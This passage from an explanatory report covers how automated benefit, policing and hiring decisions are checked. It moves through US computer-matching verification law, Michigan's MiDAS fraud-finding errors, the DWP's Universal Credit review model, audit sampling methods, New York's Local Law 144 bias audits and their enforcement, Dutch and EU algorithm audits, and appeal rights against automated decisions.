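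Article 26(10) of the AI Act, which covers searches of recorded images, comes closer to Detroit's approach. It bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. The article doesn't define what the additional evidence must be, so a police force could try to argue that a lineup is enough, which the Detroit rules would not let it do.

### Checking a match between databases

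American law has required independent checks of benefit matches since long before modern AI. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers programmes in which agencies compare federal records with other records to find, for instance, claimants with undeclared income. An agency may not cut, stop or finally refuse a payment because of a match until three things have happened:

- It has independently verified the information.
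- It has sent the person a notice with its findings and an explanation of how to contest them.
- The time for a reply has run out. This is 30 days, unless the benefit has its own time limit.

The Act also defines verification. The agency must confirm, where relevant, the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had access to it for her own use, and when she had it. Checking the dates would have cleared the cleaner.

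An agency can skip the independent check if its data integrity board, an internal committee, is highly confident that the data are accurate. This exception covers only data about who received a federal benefit and how much. An agency can also act before the notice period ends to protect public health or safety. The Act doesn't cover a state that compares two of its own databases, because no federal records are involved.

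Britain has just begun comparable matching. On 26 October 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued its first notice requiring a bank to look for accounts that suggest a claimant may not qualify, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*. Claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, generally can't have more than £16,000 in savings. A joint account with £20,000 in it might look like a breach, but the money could belong to the other holder. The DWP describes a bank's report as a prompt for further checks. Its investigators would then have to establish whether the claimant could use the money, which is the second question under the American Act.

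### Michigan's fraud findings without an investigator

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which not only flagged possible fraud but also issued the findings. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal case that reached an appeals court in 2019, described how it worked:

1. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $400 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the nine when she was out of work.
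2. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used.
3. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software found that she had committed fraud.
4. The agency demanded the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

None of these steps produced evidence of fraud. The averaging could have caused the discrepancy, and an innocent person might not have answered the questionnaire because they never saw it. The agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*.

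Two error rates are cited for MiDAS, 93% and 85%, and they cover different sets of cases. The agency first reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made by software alone and reported in late 2016 that 93% were wrong. Its completed review covered 40,195 such findings, of which about 85% were wrong, and this is the better figure for the system as a whole. If the second group included the first, as seems likely, about three-quarters of the remaining 17,768 findings were wrong.

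| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Software alone, completed review | 40,195 | about 85% |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | about 44% |

Findings in which staff took part were wrong about half as often as those made without them. Staff involvement may not account for the whole difference, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and staff may have received clearer ones. Even with staff involved, nearly 10,000 people wrongly received a fraud finding. "Wrong" here means that the agency no longer considered the case fraud. Some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake, and an investigator would have had to distinguish that from fraud at the start.

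### Reviewing 1,000 Universal Credit claims

The DWP is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks whether existing payments are correct. The department told IBTimes UK that staff will always make the decisions on those claims and that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*).

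UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament on 22 October 2026 that the department doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test if a case review doesn't count as a fraud investigation. But in the same answer the minister listed the reviews among the department's activities against fraud, so a claimant could understandably miss the distinction.

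Critics of the test often correctly cite that 21% of reviews find a payment error. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports 243,600 such reviews out of 1,149,940 up to March 2025. The share fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third. That was below the department's expectation, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

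However, a minister said in December 2024 that no algorithm-driven risk scoring was used to select these cases (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). So the 21% comes almost entirely, and perhaps wholly, from older ways of choosing claims, and doesn't measure how well the new model works.

Out of 1,000 people reviewed at that rate, about 212 have an error in their claim and 788 don't. The 212 include people the department had underpaid. The published figures don't separate underpayments from overpayments, or honest mistakes from fraud. The department says 1,000 reviews save about £1 million, though this includes an estimate of future overpayments prevented.

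The other 788 still have to prove their claims are correct. They get 14 days to send evidence, and some must find documents that are years old, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group quoted in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. The Lab adds that claimants often don't understand why the department is checking them. Someone who doesn't know which fact is in doubt has to document everything, and can't offer the short explanation that might settle the matter. The department could probably name that fact ("your rent", "your savings") without revealing how the model works.

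A better model would reduce this burden. If 40% of the claims it selected contained errors, the department could find the same 212 errors in 530 reviews and would trouble 318 people with correct claims instead of 788. Such an improvement is plausible. An earlier DWP model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances, which are early payments on new claims, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. Errors in long-running claims may be harder to predict, though. To find out, the department would need to review some randomly chosen claims alongside those the model selects.

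## Auditing the system and the people who use it

Auditors are responsible for finding out how often software flags the wrong claims, what it misses, and whether it flags some groups more than others. Case investigators can't tell, because they see only the claims the software has flagged.

Running tests is only part of this. As Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues explain in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a test produces observations, while an auditor must judge whether the evidence is adequate and state the limits of that judgement. At the invented agency, she would take eight steps:

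1. Fix the question and the criteria. "Is the software accurate?" is too vague to answer. "Were more than 10% of last month's debt notices wrong under the monthly earnings rule?" is not. She writes down the 10% before she sees any results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them.
2. Secure access to records, staff, premises and the supplier, in writing, before the work begins.
3. Test the data. She compares a batch of payroll entries with employers' own records, which would bring combined entries like the cleaner's to light.
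4. Test the software. She runs stored inputs again to see whether they give the stored scores, then changes one detail at a time, such as the date of a payment.
5. Test what the staff do. She reads decision records, sits beside reviewers, and plants wrong flags to measure the catch rate.
6. Test the outcomes. She draws a random sample of notices and establishes whether each claimant owed the money.
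7. Report the findings with their limits, including anything the agency did not let her see.
8. Follow up some months later, to check whether the agency made the changes and whether they worked.

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send in inputs and observe the outputs. With white-box access, she can also inspect the model's internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and the organisation's own test results. At a benefits agency, outside-the-box access is probably the most valuable, because inspecting the model won't reveal that Officer 117 never opened the payslips.

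The fourth step needs more than one test because a single accuracy figure can hide differences in how individual cases are classified. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different topics under different set-ups. If benefits software behaved like this, a technical choice that nobody thought of as policy would determine which claimants were flagged.

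When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, one set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although its answers hadn't changed. A rule that sent low-scoring answers to a human would have sent 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. An auditor who receives an accuracy figure should therefore ask which cases the agency left out and who chose the settings.

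### 104 wrong notices out of 400

The invented agency sent 3,850 debt notices in the month when its reviewers gave every flag a quick look. The auditor picks 400 at random, checks each against payslips, and finds 104 wrong, or 26%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 400), about 4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 22% and 30%, or roughly 850 to 1,150 notices. The agency fails because the whole range is above the 10% limit.

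The margin would have been almost the same if the 400 notices had come from a total of 385,000, though people often object that 400 is a small part of the total. How the auditor chooses the notices matters much more. If she used appeals instead, and 180 of the month's 300 appellants turned out to owe nothing, she would get 60%, but that figure would describe only people who had reason to appeal and managed to do so. A batch of files that the agency picked for her would be worse still, so she should draw the sample herself from a complete list.

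A random sample can also contain too few people from a small group. If 5% of the notices went to claimants with a disability, her sample would include only about 20 of those notices. She needs about 74 to estimate the group's error rate to within 10 percentage points, assuming it is similar to the overall rate. She can draw extra notices from that group, as long as she gives them less weight in the overall figure.

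The calculation is valid only if she can tell a wrong notice from a right one. A second auditor should therefore decide some of the 400 without seeing her answers. If the two often disagree, the 26% depends on who did the checking, and the report should include that caveat.

She cannot use the 400 to find overpayments that the software missed, so she checks the 1,000 unflagged claims whose full records the agency keeps each month. If 10 of those claimants were overpaid, she would estimate that 1% of the 95,000 unflagged claims, or about 950, were overpaid, with a range of about 500 to 1,700.

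Six months later, after the agency has fixed the payroll fault, she samples another 400 notices and finds 60 wrong (15%). The error rate has fallen by 11 percentage points, with a range of roughly 5 to 17. The improvement is almost certainly real, but the rate is still above the agency's 10% limit.

### Access and influence

Who employs the auditor largely determines what she can see, and what happens to her report.

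| Auditor | What she can usually see | Who can ignore her findings |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Almost everything, including staff, complaints and earlier tests | Managers, unless she reports to a board above them |
| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract or the law gives her | The client, unless the law demands publication or a response |
| Public audit office | Government records, usually by legal right | Ministers, though parliament can ask them why |
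| Outsider without access | Published documents and whatever the system shows the public | Everyone |

Internal auditors know the most about a system, but their findings may never leave the organization. Outsiders are free to publish what they find, but they have little information to report. An inquiry that can compel evidence can get further than either, though it normally starts only after serious harm.

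Paid outside auditors often have less access than their clients expect. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of New York's audit law, reports that an employer that rents hiring software usually has no access to the supplier's training data or to how its model works, and neither does the auditor it hires. The auditor may have to rely on figures that the supplier chose to provide.

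### New York's hiring audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones $500 to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

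The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the city's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84.

The law sets no pass mark. Employers don't have to act on a bad result, according to official guidance cited in the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. In practice people compare the ratio with 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

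Only one group in the city's example falls below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90, so the figure is mostly noise. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants. Leaving them out makes statistical sense in a single audit, but if every auditor does it, nobody finds out how the software treats the smallest groups. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had left out 20% of the ratios in published reports for this reason, mostly ratios for Indigenous groups.

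### Flagged three times as often, with a ratio of 0.94

Unlike hiring software, which selects people for something they want, the invented agency's software selects them for something they don't want, so the impact ratio can be badly misleading.

Suppose group A makes about 66,700 of the month's 100,000 claims and group B makes about 33,300. The software flags 3% of group A's claims and 9% of group B's, or about 2,000 and 3,000 claims. An auditor who copies the hiring method treats not being flagged as the favourable outcome, which 97% of group A's claims and 91% of group B's receive. The ratio is 0.91 / 0.97 = 0.94, well above 0.8, even though the software flags group B's claims three times as often.

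Both figures are correct. The first looks reassuring because nearly everyone in both groups escapes being flagged, so the two escape rates must be close. If the software flags 3% of group A, it could flag up to 22.4% of group B, more than seven times as often, before the ratio of escape rates fell below 0.8. When an outcome is rare and harmful, the auditor should report how often people in each group suffer it.

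Even the threefold difference doesn't show whether the software treats group B unfairly, because group B might have more irregular pay and so more real overpayments. The auditor needs to know which flags are wrong, and that can vary widely even when the flag rates are the same. Both columns below contain 2,000 wrong flags in total.

| Measure | Flags equally accurate for both groups | Flags less accurate for B |
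|---|---|---|
| Ratio of unflagged rates | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Flag rate of B compared with A | 3 times | 3 times |
| Wrong flags in A | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |
| Wrong flags in B | 1,200 of 3,000 (40%) | 1,600 of 3,000 (53%) |
| Wrong flags per 1,000 claims | A: 12, B: 36 | A: 6, B: 48 |

From the left-hand column, a manager could say that a flag means the same thing for both groups, and someone in group B could reply that the agency wrongly accuses her group three times as often. They're both right. Choosing between their measures is a judgement about fairness, and the auditor should make it openly in the first step, before she knows which measure makes the agency look better.

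Local Law 144 has a similar problem with tools that give scores. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

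### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the documents the law requires. The students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had published a report.

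Nobody can know whether about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether that description fits, so two companies could use identical software and only one of them need an audit. When Wright and colleagues asked the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

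The study calls this "null compliance". A missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't cover its tool, or is hiding a bad result. Some employers are apparently hiding results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covers and then declined to publish the results. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking, though it may have stopped using the tool.

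An employer might have sound financial reasons to do this. Local Law 144 could cost it at most $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, according to Wright and colleagues. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the plaintiff. That risk has probably grown since December 2025, when New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect alone.

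Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, while Wright and colleagues had found only 9 such ratios among 386. Both results can be true because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios, and one audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations). If ratios fell below 0.8 at random at a rate of 9 in 386, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

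Gerchick and colleagues' more serious finding is that in 83% of the audits, the auditor had to leave out some applicants because their race or sex was unknown. To see how much this could matter, the researchers put all the unknown applicants into one group and assumed first that the tool rejected them all, then that it selected them all. In the city's example, which leaves out 250 people, the published ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

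On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed how many people were missing could actually be below 0.8. On the more realistic assumption that the missing people resembled the others in race and sex, the share would be 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real applicants. The rules allow test data when an employer has too little historical data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the scores with a standard random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so they tend to produce ratios close to 1 even if the tool is biased.

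### Seventeen problems where the city found one

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025.

His staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

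New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main figures.

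The department had taken the 32 names from academic and ACLU lists of employers that had published something. Employers that had ignored the law entirely could not appear on those lists, so even a perfect check of the 32 would have missed the worst cases.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to find out why so few people complain, or to look for violators without waiting for a complaint. The first recommendation matters most because the complaint hotline was broken, so the low number of complaints doesn't show whether non-compliance is widespread.

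Enforcement may become stricter. The department has had a new commissioner for most of 2026, and it has more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities, alongside prices and subscriptions.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines central government's spending and performance, chose its own subjects rather than relying on volunteers. It first published a checklist in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) because the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. The checklist covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics.

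The Court then applied it to nine algorithms used by public bodies. Some were simple aids, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address, while others made partly automated decisions. Six failed the basic requirements, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the Court used a risk analysis to choose the nine, so 67% can't be taken as the failure rate for all Dutch government software. An algorithm could also fail a basic requirement and still give right answers, for example if an agency had accurate software but no record of who could change it.

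The Court also warned, as auditors seldom do, about the risks of stopping an algorithm. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, the Court pointed out that staff had more to do by hand and received fewer warnings of misuse. An auditor who recommends switching a system off should compare it with what the staff will do instead.

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used for its report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 systems, 167 of them still experimental. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register of algorithms, and the Court saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low-risk. New York has the same problem, although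 the Dutch government audits itself much more seriously.

New York City likewise relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The state Comptroller criticised this practice in a review that City & State (2026) reported in August. The city's technology office answered that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list is welcome, but nobody can tell from it how many tools are missing.

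The Court of Audit's findings don't bind ministers, and change can take years. In February 2026, nearly four years after the audit, NL Times reported plans to discontinue CAS, a Dutch police algorithm for predicting crime and one of the nine algorithms audited. The audit may not have been the reason for those plans.

### Large platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act closes some of the gaps in the New York law. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission names them publicly, so a company can't quietly decide that the law doesn't apply to it, and a missing report is easy to notice.

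Each company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It has to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer her questions. The auditor's report ends with an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or has comments, the company has one month to adopt its own report on what it will do about her recommendations, and must justify any that it rejects. The company later publishes both reports.

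The audit covers people as well as software. For example, when a platform removes someone's post and she complains, the Act requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on her complaint, and the platform may not rely on automated means alone. To check this properly, an auditor has to read the complaints policy and also find out how long the staff spend on a complaint and how often they change the result, as she would at the invented agency.

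The first reports came out in late 2024, most of them from large accounting and consulting firms. The Act's wording makes the auditors' job difficult. Many of its duties require "reasonable" or "effective" measures, and an auditor can't test for either until somebody defines the word as a number or a procedure. If she adopts the company's own definition, she may only confirm that the company meets a standard it set itself. Yorke found a related gap in the 37 British and EU documents she analysed on AI in public services. The documents call for organisations to test their systems, but often let them choose the metrics and decide which results are acceptable.

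### Newer American rules

Several American states have since regulated hiring software without requiring audits like New York's. Illinois's HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell staff that they use it, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, also relies on notices. It lets courts consider an employer's bias testing as evidence, so employers there benefit from testing, which in New York may mostly cause them trouble.

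Two other measures concern groups other than employers. Illinois SB 315 concerns AI developers. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency from 2027 before conducting audits that state law requires, and would have let the public report misconduct. Neither approach can replace an audit of the organisation that uses the software. An audit of the supplier would not have examined the invented agency's threshold of 0.70 or its reviewers' 16.8 minutes per file.

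### Who pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144 and the Digital Services Act, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the company, which could hire someone else next year.

Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, including in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. The firm may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may have kept the reports to themselves. Outsiders can't tell which is true of an auditor unless the law makes every result public.

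Defenders of private auditing rightly say that someone has to pay, that companies have always paid the accountants who check their books, and that public audit offices could not examine every employer in a city. But none of this requires the company to choose its auditor. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed how industrial pollution inspectors were hired and paid. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid the inspectors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers instead assigned inspectors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These inspectors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Bias in software is harder to measure than pollution, so the checks might work less well, but the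 incentives are much the same.

The existing laws deal mainly with direct ties between auditors and the companies they audit. Local Law 144 disqualifies anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or supplier during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. The Digital Services Act also excludes firms that sold related services to the platform in the previous twelve months, bars fees that depend on the result, and limits a firm to ten consecutive years of auditing the same platform. These rules stop firms from auditing their own work, but even with the ten-year limit they do little about an auditor's wish to be hired again.

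Liability could give auditors a different incentive. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, so an auditor who approves a biased tool mostly risks her reputation and a dispute with the client. A rejected applicant has no contract with her and would have difficulty suing her. If applicants could sue for careless audits, auditors would have more reason to examine missing data before passing a tool. The usual objection is that they would also charge more, promise less and define their questions so narrowly that they could hardly be wrong. That seems likely if they are liable for every harm the software causes, but less so if they are liable only for checks they claimed to have done but didn't.

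The invented agency can adopt the useful parts of all this without waiting for a law. Its board, rather than the manager who runs the software, could choose the auditor, agree a fixed fee for three years, and promise in advance to publish the report whatever it contains. With the fee settled, the auditor could report the 104 wrong notices without risking next year's work.

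## Deciding an appeal against an automated decision

The auditor found 104 wrong notices in her sample, but she has no power to cancel them. Unless the agency withdraws them, each claimant has to challenge their own debt before an appeal officer.

Suppose the cleaner does this. The notice is dated 5 March, and she appeals on 20 April. The invented agency allows one month, or thirteen with a good excuse, and it is already deducting €124 a month from her benefit. The appeal officer takes seven steps:

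1. Check the notice and the time limit. The appeal is about two weeks late, so the officer asks why, and learns that the letter went to an old address. He accepts the appeal.
2. Suspend the effect, if the rules allow it. If the appeal takes nine months and the deductions continue, the agency will have collected €1,116 of the €1,240 before anyone decides whether she owes it.
3. Obtain the whole decision record, not a summary that the agency wrote for the appeal, which might leave out how quickly Officer 117 approved the flag.
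4. Hear new facts, and let each side answer what the other has sent. The cleaner may have a letter from her employer explaining the combined payroll entry.
5. Decide the case, either afresh or only for legality, depending on the officer's powers.
6. Give reasons that name the evidence, the rule and the result. If the debt falls, the decision should also order the agency to repay the instalments. If it stands, the cleaner needs to know where she can go next.
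7. Report any general fault to the people who run the software.

Appeal bodies make mistakes at these steps too. In Britain, the First-tier Tribunal hears appeals against the DWP's benefit decisions, and the Upper Tribunal corrects the First-tier Tribunal's legal errors. In *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)*, Johnston (2026) dealt with a tribunal that did its own research, got a wrong answer and used it to judge the claimant's credibility without letting the claimant respond. An appeal officer who relied on a chatbot's answer could easily make the same mistake. Another tribunal held a hearing without a claimant who had asked to take part (Johnston (2026), in *PD v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)*). In *MN v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (II)*, Butler (2026) found that a third tribunal had counted a man's failure to give details of an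 earlier request against him, though nobody had asked him for them.

The agency's own papers can also mislead an appeal officer. Wright (2024), in *RA v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (Universal Credit)*, criticised a DWP response that did not mention the regulation central to the case. The department had granted the benefit early in the pandemic, when it was taking claims on trust, and later revised the award because the claimant failed to verify his identity. The judge held that this failure did not by itself show that the department had been wrong about his identity. An officer who relied only on the department's response would have had no reason to ask whether it had been wrong.

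### Deciding afresh or only for legality

An officer who decides an appeal afresh takes the agency's place and works out the right decision. In the cleaner's case, the officer again determines whether she earned more than €1,000 in February. An officer who reviews legality checks whether the agency applied the right rule, considered the relevant evidence, treated her fairly and gave adequate reasons.

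The two approaches often lead to different results, as three versions of the invented case show.

| What the agency did | Fresh decision | Legality review |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored payslips that show €900 for February | Cancels the debt | Annuls the decision and usually sends it back |
| Weighed the payslips against conflicting evidence and reached a wrong but defensible view | Cancels the debt | Lets the debt stand |
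| Ignored payslips that show €1,800 for February | Upholds the debt | May annul it, but the agency can impose it again |

British benefit tribunals decide cases afresh. In *EF v The London Borough of Bromley*, a council had stopped a woman's housing benefit, and the First-tier Tribunal dismissed her appeal because she would now have to claim a different benefit. The Upper Tribunal judge held that the First-tier Tribunal could have replaced the council's decision with the one the council should have made, which might have meant stopping the benefit only for a limited period. These tribunals can hear new evidence about the past, such as a payslip that nobody had seen, but they can't take account of changes in circumstances after the decision.

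The Upper Tribunal mainly looks for errors of law, so winning there may only get a claimant another hearing. In *Woman wrongly denied Pip for using noise-cancelling headphones and Alexa, court rules*, Toth reports on a lecturer with autism and ADHD who relied on phone alarms and a smart speaker to remember to eat and take medication. The First-tier Tribunal had refused to count them as aids for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, because people without health conditions use them too. Judge Ann Humphrey found this legally wrong and sent the case to a new panel, so the lecturer did not yet have the benefit.

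Courts are reluctant to substitute their own decision because parliament has usually given the decision to somebody else. South African courts, for instance, first consider whether they are in as good a position as the agency to decide and whether the answer is a foregone conclusion. A case that depends on payslips, like the cleaner's, would probably meet both conditions, while one that depends on a disputed medical assessment might meet neither.

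A fresh decision is clearly the better remedy for a mistake in one person's data. But a legality review can cover the rule that the software applies to everybody, which a fresh decision usually can't. If the rule is unlawful, a court can strike it down for everyone, including people who never appealed.

### Three rights under data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 22C of its UK version both give a person three rights against a solely automated decision that the law allows. The wording differs slightly, but the rights do much the same work:

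- **To make representations**, or in the EU text to express her point of view. The cleaner can tell the agency that the entry covered two months.
- **To obtain human intervention.** Somebody at the agency has to consider her case.
- **To contest the decision.** She can argue that the result is wrong and ask the agency to change it.

An agency has to let a person affected by an automated decision make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If it offers a comment box that nobody reads, she can make representations but gets no human intervention. If a clerk takes her call, runs the software again and reads out the same score, she has reached a human who can't change anything. The ICO's draft guidance rightly treats these rights as separate.

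All three are rights against the organisation that made the decision, so they lead to an internal reconsideration, not a hearing before an independent judge. None expressly suspends the debt in the meantime. Under the EU rules, the agency must normally respond within a month, but can take two more months for complex or numerous requests. The cleaner can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

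The rights cover only decisions that are solely automated, so the agency could answer that Officer 117 approved the debt. The cleaner would then need the decision record to prove that the approval was not meaningful involvement. Organisations therefore have an incentive to claim that their staff reviewed a decision, since this lets them avoid both the restrictions on automation and the duty to provide these safeguards.

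A claimant can appeal under benefits law whether a person or a machine made the decision, so her right of appeal doesn't depend on this argument. If she wants her money back, an appeal is usually the place to start.

### Asking the agency to look again

In Britain a claimant must normally ask the DWP to reconsider a decision, which the department calls mandatory reconsideration, before she can appeal to the tribunal. A minister told Parliament that 88,500 requests about universal credit and 71,000 about PIP were outstanding in October 2026. According to Toth, claimants who then appeal join a queue of 129,000 cases and wait nine months on average.

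Internal reconsideration is free for the claimant, and staff can correct an obvious mistake in minutes. But some people give up after a second refusal, including some who would have won at the tribunal. Suppose 100 wrongly charged claimants at the invented agency ask for reconsideration and the agency corrects 30 of the debts. If half of the other 70 go on to the tribunal and it decides 90% of those 35 cases correctly, about 32 claimants win. The two stages together correct about 62 debts. If all 100 claimants had gone straight to the tribunal, it would have corrected 90 with the same accuracy.

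Reconsideration also becomes a barrier when the agency controls the document a claimant needs to appeal. In *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (Wikeley, 2025), a man disputed how the DWP had treated his housing costs. The department declined to issue a reconsideration notice because a "policy issue" was involved, and the First-tier Tribunal threw out his appeal because he had no notice. The Upper Tribunal allowed his appeal, holding that the department's conduct could only mean it had considered whether to revise the decision.

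Other claimants had the same problem. In the Upper Tribunal case *GB v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the DWP had left a woman's housing costs out of her award from around July 2020 and then disputed whether her appeal was valid. The department had confirmed that it wouldn't change its decision, and the judge directed a new tribunal to treat that confirmation as a completed reconsideration. *SP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, also in the Upper Tribunal, involved a debt much like the cleaner's, an alleged overpayment of universal credit to a student. She asked for reconsideration three times in eleven days in June 2023, and her case also went back to the First-tier Tribunal.

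The tribunals have been widening this route for years. In 2017 three judges ruled that the government's restrictions on appeals were unlawful, as reported in Garden Court North Chambers' *Late Mandatory Reconsideration Scheme ruled unlawful* (2017). The department could no longer block a claimant's appeal by refusing to consider her request because it was late, provided she had made it within the outer time limit. A three-judge panel returned to the subject in *(1) TR (2) GD v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (Williams, West and Stout, 2025) and disapproved parts of several earlier rulings. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Social security appeal rights strengthened by major appeal court decision*, a request for revision based on an official's error can in principle lead to an appeal on the full merits, even if the claimant fails to prove that error. The barristers' chambers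 represented one of the claimants, so this is the winning side's interpretation.

A claimant who gets a correction should also check its start date. Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code* (2023) explains that a revision can correct a decision from the day it took effect, while a supersession changes it only from a later date. If the invented agency accepted the cleaner's payslips but superseded its decision with effect from June, her file would look corrected, but she would still owe the debt for February.

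### South Africa's online-only appeal

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It pays R370 a month (about $23), and people whose monthly income is above R624 don't qualify. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks each applicant against government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity. It also checks how much money arrived in the applicant's bank account that month.

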